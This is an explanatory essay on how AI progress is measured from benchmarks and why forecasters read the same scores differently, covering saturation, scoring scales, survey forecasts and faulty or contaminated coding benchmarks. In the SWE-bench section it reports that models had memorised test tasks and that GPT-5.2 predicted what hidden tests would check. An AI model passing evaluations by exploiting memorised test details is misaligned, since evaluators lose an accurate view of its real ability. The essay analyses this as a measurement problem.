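# Measuring AI progress when forecasters disagree about which benchmarks count

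## From a test score to a claim about AI progress

Measuring AI progress means trying to put numbers on what AI models can do and how fast they are improving. Most of those numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Developers publish a model's scores when they release it, and forecasters extend the trend in scores to estimate when AI will be able to do, for example, a programmer's job.

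A benchmark score records how many questions a model got right when it was run in a particular way. A forecast is a much larger claim, and reaching one takes six steps: choosing the tasks, running the model on them, scoring the answers, placing the score on a scale, inferring an ability from it, and predicting an effect in the world. Official guidance is mostly about the early steps. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union issued a similar guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which expressly excludes the interpretation of results, the part forecasters disagree about most.

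### The six steps on one mathematics test

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built to be hard for AI. Its top level, Tier 4, now holds 43 problems, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. According to QbitAI (量子位), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), each author spent some weeks on a small piece of research and then compressed the result into a question that a computer could mark. The test therefore cannot include proofs that a mathematician has to read. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who automate marking drift towards abilities that a machine can easily score. Which model ranks first also depends on the subject. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's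 GPT-6 Astra holds the record on Epoch's combined score for mathematics but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the one for software engineering.

A score also depends on how the model is run. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model can execute Python code and has a hard limit of one million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. At 660,000 tokens it must submit an answer. Epoch raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out. The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step through a task, can matter more than these settings. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a specialised scaffold that rival developers could not use and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

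A correct answer on Tier 4 earns one point, and anything else earns nothing. The marking can still go wrong. Epoch AI reports in the change log of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that in January 2026 it found a fault in its grader for one problem and an error in the wording of another, and adjusted the scores of the affected models.

The result is a percentage, a scale that only compares models given the same test. Other scales allow broader comparisons. A time horizon measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number.

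A claim about a model's ability goes beyond the questions in the test. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for the wider population because it also reflects chance in which questions were chosen, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Even that wider population covers much less than mathematical ability as a whole.

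The last step is to make a claim about something the test doesn't measure. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanies a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI development, tries to predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's two methods starts by predicting when AI will max out RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, and then adds time to close the remaining gaps between the benchmark and the job. A RE-Bench score provides little evidence about how long closing those gaps will take.

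### Three things people mean by "reliable"

When people call a benchmark reliable, they may mean that repeating the test would give the same result, that it measures the ability it names, or that the size of a gain means something. A benchmark can do well in one of these senses and badly in another.

Repeatability is the easiest to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on an earlier version of Tier 4, one through the ChatGPT website and one on Epoch's own scaffold. The model solved six problems in each run, but eight different problems in total. NIST's statistical work found a similar pattern on two reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged about 83% on both, but their results were much more consistent across attempts at the same question on one task than on the other. The average score doesn't show that difference, which matters to anyone who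 relies on a model. Researchers at Princeton University, drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, have urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective of testing, alongside accuracy.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A test can give consistent results without having it. ReXVQA is a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the benchmark's public questions with the X-rays removed, and tested it on questions held back from training. It outscored all the leading models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Repeating the test would very probably give a similar score, since the clues the model picked up from one set of questions worked on another. But the score cannot measure the ability to read X-rays,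 because the model answered the questions without them.

Ordinary models also benefit from the flaw that model was built to expose. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their scores on six widely used visual benchmarks when the images were missing. One of the six, *MMMU-Pro*, offers ten options per question, so random guessing would score about 10%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports a score of 51% on it from the options alone.

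### How a gap in ability becomes a score

Whether the size of a gain means anything is a question about the scale, and it takes a little mathematics. Suppose that a model's ability and a problem's difficulty lie on the same scale, and let x be the ability minus the difficulty. The logistic curve turns that gap into a chance of success:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If the model's ability equals the problem's difficulty, x is 0 and the chance is 50%. If the model falls one unit short, x is −1 and the chance is 27%. If it is two units ahead, x is 2 and the chance is 88%. The curve is a stretched S, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, and it never reaches 0% or 100%.

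When the model improves by one unit on a test whose problems are all equally hard, the gain in its expected score depends on where it started. Going from x = −1 to x = 0 adds 23 percentage points, going from 2 to 3 adds 7, and going from 3 to 4 adds 3. So a score that flattens near the top is poor evidence that progress has slowed, and a steep climb through the middle is poor evidence that it has sped up.

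In practice, nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so statisticians estimate both together from the pattern of right and wrong answers, using an item response model. NIST used a related method on 22 language models and found that, on a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. Models may find different questions hard than people do, or the writers may have misjudged. The curve also relies on the assumption that one unit of ability is the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius is, and a good fit to the answers does not prove that.

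### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. Saturation used to take years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay challenging for years now saturate in months, and Tier 4 is an example.

Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025 because models were catching up with the three easier tiers. Epoch suggested on its page of sample problems that some might resist AI for decades. QbitAI put the best score at launch at about 5%, and Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% (three problems out of 48) for OpenAI's o4-mini a few days later. By January 2026 the record was 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro then raised it to 38%, according to Epoch AI's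 *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Astra had also solved the one problem that no model had solved before. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas this solution came close to Pantone's own.

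But the test changed during this period. OpenAI had found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, and after an audit Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. Even a solver who made no mistakes might have lost marks on as many as 19 problems in the old version. Some of the rise from 38% in the spring to 75% and 88% in June may therefore come from the revision rather than from better models. The revision cannot explain the whole rise, because the three problems that o4-mini had solved would make up only 7% of the unpublished problems in the revised tier.

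On the logistic curve, ability estimates become less reliable near a perfect score. Epoch keeps 41 of the 43 problems private, and 97.6% is 40 right out of 41. If the problems were all equally hard, going from 20 right answers to 21 would imply a rise in ability of about 0.1 units. Going from 39 to 40 would imply about 0.7, so one slip or lucky answer near the top moves the estimate about seven times as far as one in the middle. A model that got all 41 right would have no finite estimate and could be slightly or vastly better than Astra.

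The ceiling can also be below 100%. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, stopped being informative once scores reached about 90%. Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% by answering correctly.

The usual remedy is a harder test, but on a test that is too hard, a weak model and an even weaker one both score zero, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI released a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. Four other models solved none, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, whose Tier 4 scores were 13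 points apart.

Within two weeks, the same model scored 97.6% on one mathematics test and 3% on another from the same organisation. Both scores are correct, but no one can join them into a trend line without a common scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* attributes the difficulty of long-run forecasting to this succession of tests whose scores can't be compared.

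### The same score, opposite conclusions

Even if someone found such a scale, and the tests on it were repeatable, forecasters could still disagree at the last two steps, and some already have. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, brought together two camps. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid development. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had written *AI as Normal Technology*, expected AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. All five thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for the leading models of the day.

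Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these benchmarks have poor construct validity, so a top score on a programming test does not mean that a programmer's job is easy to automate. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller, and they treat some benchmarks, including RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Both camps had already allowed for the same high scores, so neither has much reason to change its mind if those scores arrive on schedule.

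## What forecasters disagree about when they read the same scores

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which the website AI Digest asked people to predict what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, says AI Digest found most of them through its posts on X and its newsletter.

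Nearly three quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, in most cases five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

### Scores, revenue and risk in the 2025 survey

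Respondents forecast the best score that any AI would reach by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks. RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, scores the starting code given to a model as 0 and a human expert's reference solution as 1, so a score can exceed 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python software projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath here means the three original tiers, without Tier 4.

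| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench.

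While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of 24%. Binksmith and colleagues note that this already beat the median year-ahead forecast of the people who had answered before the announcement. The accuracy of the overall median therefore owes a lot to respondents who answered afterwards. The RE-Bench outcome is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

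On Cybench, some respondents reasoned that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The organisers had also given them an outdated best score of 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

The most striking miss was on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue (current income projected over a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion. Here too the organisers had supplied an outdated starting point, $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that the forecast would still have been too low with a correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew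 to about 4.8 times its starting level.

Forecasts of scores look more accurate than forecasts of effects in the world partly because a percentage cannot go above 100, while revenue has no ceiling. Respondents expected the Cybench score to rise from 35% to 62%, and it rose to 82%. On the logistic curve from the previous section, if all Cybench tasks were equally hard, the expected rise would be a gain of about 1.1 units of ability and the actual rise about 2.1 units. Measured that way, progress on Cybench was nearly double what respondents expected, so their forecast for it was no better than their forecast for revenue.

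The miss on biological risk is harder to interpret. OpenAI used to grade its models' potential to help someone create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and respondents gave a 30% chance that a model would reach the "high" grade in 2025. Many doubted that AI could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI counts the outcome as a yes and the forecast as an underestimate. However, OpenAI replaced its grading system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues still expected to declare the question unresolvable. Even a clear yes would be weak evidence about the forecasters' judgement, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

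Respondents underestimated some of AI's effects but overestimated its effect on public opinion. The median respondent thought that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, also erred in both directions. In a retrospective on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra judged those forecasts somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

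Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, by a margin that chance could explain.

This is a weak test of who is right about the longer term. It covers one year and five benchmarks whose scores tend to rise together, so it provides fewer than five separate trials. Because 90% of all respondents expected such machines by 2040, the "later" group included few people who expected them to take many decades. The comparison does show that a year of benchmark results was not enough to separate the two groups.

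### Three disagreements inside one forecast

Anyone who forecasts from test scores has to estimate how fast the scores will rise, how well they measure the relevant ability, and how much of that ability the predicted event requires. Two forecasters can agree on any two of these estimates and still make predictions that are decades apart.

Forecasters disagree about how fast scores will rise, particularly outside AI Digest's circle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. The institute had earlier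 found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

Errors of this kind often become apparent within months, but the other two disagreements can last much longer. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides of the *AI 2027* debate spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none, according to their account in *Asterisk*. They even agreed that AI in 2029 might score highly on benchmarks and still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.

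### Lifland and Erdil: do benchmarks stand for the work?

According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland's and Ege Erdil's forecasts differ mainly because they trust benchmarks to different degrees. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Erdil, a former Epoch researcher, co-founded the company Mechanize.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) objects that forecasters with short timelines never say exactly which trend they are extending. Erdil argues that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, meaning jobs people can do entirely from a computer. Erdil says people instead extrapolate how impressive AI seems, and that nobody knows how impressive it must become before it can do those jobs.

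Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that they could do from home, which Erdil scales up to roughly $20 trillion for the world. AI revenue of about that size would plausibly indicate that AI was doing all this work. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, between seven and eight doublings short of $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, AI would automate remote work in seven or eight years. But fast-growing industries usually slow down, and if the growth rate fell by about 30% with each doubling, automation would take decades. In April 2025, Erdil's median estimate was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of automation within ten.

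Lifland accepts that there is a gap between doing well on a benchmark and doing a job, but tries to estimate its size, as the RE-Bench method in *AI 2027* does. The *AI 2027* timelines model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for factors the model left out.

Each side has some evidence. A high score on RE-Bench could easily overstate what AI can do in a laboratory, because the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. Erdil adds that AI revenue per chip had stayed roughly constant since ChatGPT's release, although models had become far more capable. But revenue is Erdil's preferred indicator, and in 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue grew much faster than even the AI Digest respondents had expected. That growth points towards shorter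 timelines, even though one year does not refute a forecast of gradual slowing and Erdil was extrapolating Nvidia's sales rather than AI companies' income.

The two also differ over how much work AI must be able to automate before its progress speeds up substantially. Lifland thinks AI that automates AI research could greatly speed up its own improvement, so that the automation of most other work follows soon after. Erdil expects a shortage of computing power and real-world data to hold this back, and thinks substantial acceleration has to wait until AI has automated much of the economy. He gives only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold in the next decade without a large increase in chips.

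Erdil's views have also changed a lot. In an earlier dialogue called *AI Timelines*, his median estimate for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Lifland's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

### Changing the yardstick: the AI Futures Project in 2026

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months, and with the threshold unknown, they have moved in both directions. In December 2025 the project lengthened its timelines. Kokotajlo, who leads it, said at the time that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In the spring the project shortened its timelines again.

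At that point the project's model relied on the time horizons that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates from software tasks. The aim was to predict the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

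The logarithm is the number of doublings left. In April 2026 the best time horizon at 80% success was about 1.5 hours. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, so a one-year horizon was a little over ten doublings away. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach one year in about three and a half years, in autumn 2029.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adopted roughly that doubling time. Kokotajlo cut the estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5, mainly because newer measurements showed faster growth. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because of how impressive Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been. At a steady four months per doubling, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months. The reduction may have been sensible, but METR's measurements cannot establish whether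 one year or three is right.

Kokotajlo's new median was mid-2028, more than a year earlier than the simple calculation gives. The full model lets doublings get shorter as AI improves and lets AI speed up research. The data also do not settle how much shorter the doublings get.

By August the project was less confident in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called its weaknesses "huge". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how far growth will outpace a steady exponential. Lifland and his coauthors kept time horizons as one of three methods and gave the most weight to a new one, coding uplift, which is how much faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

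The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the figure from the full model, delays that date by only three or four months.

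The forecast is more sensitive to the starting point. AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, which could well be too high. Starting from 1.2 rather than 2 delays the forecast date for the Automated Coder by about a year, and starting from 4 brings it forward by eight months. The project now relies on an uncertain measurement of the present instead of an unknown threshold, which is probably an improvement because better studies could reduce the uncertainty.

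The third method relates the leading AI company's annualised revenue to its models' scores on Epoch's capability index. So far, a 15-point gain on the index has accompanied a tenfold rise in revenue. The forecasters then guess how much the company would be earning when the Automated Coder arrives. The AI Futures Project therefore now extrapolates the same kind of trend as Erdil, but it stops at the revenue of a company that has automated coding, while Erdil's $20 trillion corresponds to the automation of all remote work.

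All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the same people chose the inputs for all the methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing its inputs.

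Another check compares *AI 2027*'s predictions with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, concluded in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% using data up to July. The number depends on how they average the predictions. In February, grouping them into categories gave 58–66%, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The average also doesn't show how far uplift lags behind the other measures. Uplift lags partly because the project has since lowered its estimate of what uplift was when the scenario began. A forecaster who cares most about uplift would say that progress is well behind the scenario's schedule.

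### November 2026: one company's speed and the limits of open-ended work

The next revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this to a 1.7x speedup from AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

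These forecasters now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. A company with such an AI would do better to rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without it. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The update uses several methods, and their central dates range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from running the existing model many times with different assumptions and keeping only the runs in which AI has sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. This makes the model fit the new figure but does not explain why that figure was so unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues say they reached no firm conclusion about this. When they also require a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates move later.

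The other methods extend recent trends, including the uplift staff report and the share of research tasks Anthropic says it has automated. Most of the evidence therefore comes from one company, through METR's assessment or the company's own staff. If that evidence is wrong, several of the methods will be wrong together. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also finds it odd that they needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace.

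Benchmark scores now play almost no part in this argument. The AI Futures Project believes it can see research itself speeding up, so it no longer asks how well a test represents research.

On the same day, 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published a very different reading in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They too expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But most attempts to measure progress towards that use tasks whose results are easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. As a first test, they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, which expert reviewers rejected.

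Unlike a score on RE-Bench, that is direct evidence about the kind of work at issue. But it comes from a single early round of tests, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat regularly with newer models and better scaffolds. If reviewers start accepting the papers within a year or so, that will suggest the chasm is temporary.

METR's estimate and the rejected papers could both be right. AI might double a company's pace by writing the code and running the experiments while people still decide what is worth trying. The important question then is how soon AI can take over those decisions. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on verifiable tasks testing "research taste", the skill of picking promising experiments. Lifland and colleagues see fast progress in research taste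 as a reason to expect a superhuman researcher soon, while Kapoor and colleagues think success on verifiable tasks leaves the main question open.

They would also disagree about what would happen if AI did become a superb researcher. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and drug companies found faster ways to run them.

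### What wider panels expect

Most experts expect much slower AI progress than the AI Futures Project does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026, before the autumn's news. The institute asked about time horizons and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost.

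The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase expected for the year had already happened.

The answers indirectly suggest how much these forecasters rely on time horizons. The median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028 but AGI only in 2047, so that group sees a model that usually completes a full day's software work as still far from one that can do most professional jobs. The experts expected AGI in 2050, but they also expected the eight-hour horizon to take until 2030, which would mean a sharp slowdown from the recent doubling rate. They therefore already disagree with the AI Futures Project about how fast scores will rise. Both AGI dates assume that most of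 the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median forecaster in each group gave an 80% chance.

Forecasters can also disagree about economic growth when they assume the same AI progress. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investment writer Joachim Klement summarises a 2026 survey in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public to estimate growth under three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Even in the rapid-progress scenario, only the AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year.

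## What can change a score besides the model's ability

AI Digest's respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 80.9%. They may have overestimated the models, but faulty tasks may also have lowered the score. About a sixth of the benchmark's tasks have since turned out to be so flawed that even an excellent programmer would probably fail them, and a model that solved only the rest would score about 83%.

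Faulty tasks are one of several things that can change a score while the model's ability stays the same. Developers can train models towards a test and choose which results to publish. Scores also depend on the software around the model, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and luck. A constant fault mostly shifts a trend line up or down, but one that appears or disappears midway can look like a change in the pace of progress.

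### Wrong answers

The simplest fault is a wrong answer in the answer key. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by experts in many subjects. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed its text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the benchmark. If FutureHouse's rate held for all of those questions, about 5% of the benchmark's answers would be doubtful.

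That is enough to matter near the top of the scale, where a model loses points for correct answers. The review did little to discourage developers from using the benchmark. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in the 2025 model announcements that Baack and colleagues studied came after FutureHouse published the review. The remedy is to recheck the questions and drop the bad ones, and the testing company Artificial Analysis now uses a refined set of 1,000 questions.

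### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from problems that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works.

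Some SWE-bench tasks were impossible, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to each task. OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which developers then used widely to report progress in programming.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

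The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that it reads type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One task comes from a code change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that fault but failed the tests for the other two.

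OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other tasks are sound, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, and a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score 83.6%. Scores should therefore flatten somewhat at around 81%, even if the models kept improving at the same pace.

Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, raises scores. SWE-bench tasks come from public code, which developers also use to train models. OpenAI first noticed the problem when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, worth about six percentage points in total. One of them needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the information that a later version of the software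 had introduced such a parameter, and a prediction that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to try different prompts, and another model judged how much task-specific detail the answers revealed. All three models had memorized some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number.

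OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Questioning the models proved that they had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score. The case for dropping the benchmark doesn't depend on such an estimate. Faulty tests could be lowering scores by as much as 16 points and contamination could be raising them by an unknown amount, so a six-point rise is weak evidence of better programming ability. The findings are also easier to believe because OpenAI built the benchmark it was criticising.

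### The replacement had faults too

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with longer and more realistic tasks. When questioned the same way, models had shown fewer and milder signs of contamination on it, and none could recite a complete fix. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

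OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this reversal. On the benchmark's 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

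In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong user describes a separate audit of all the tasks, which found 15–24% of them unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but the two may not conflict, because OpenAI's includes tasks that are too easy. The engineers thought the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was a test so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

If the audit is right, only 66–73% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are sound. A model that scores 80.3% must then have gotten at least 8 to 14 points from broken tasks. The tests may have been lax, the model may have remembered the original code or guessed what the tests required, or the reviewers may have been too strict. OpenAI's figures do not separate these explanations, so nobody can correct the score by simply subtracting points.

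OpenAI's remedies include putting passwords on test data and adding "canary strings", unusual text that lets developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it. It also wants experienced programmers to write new tasks for testing, which costs more than collecting existing ones.

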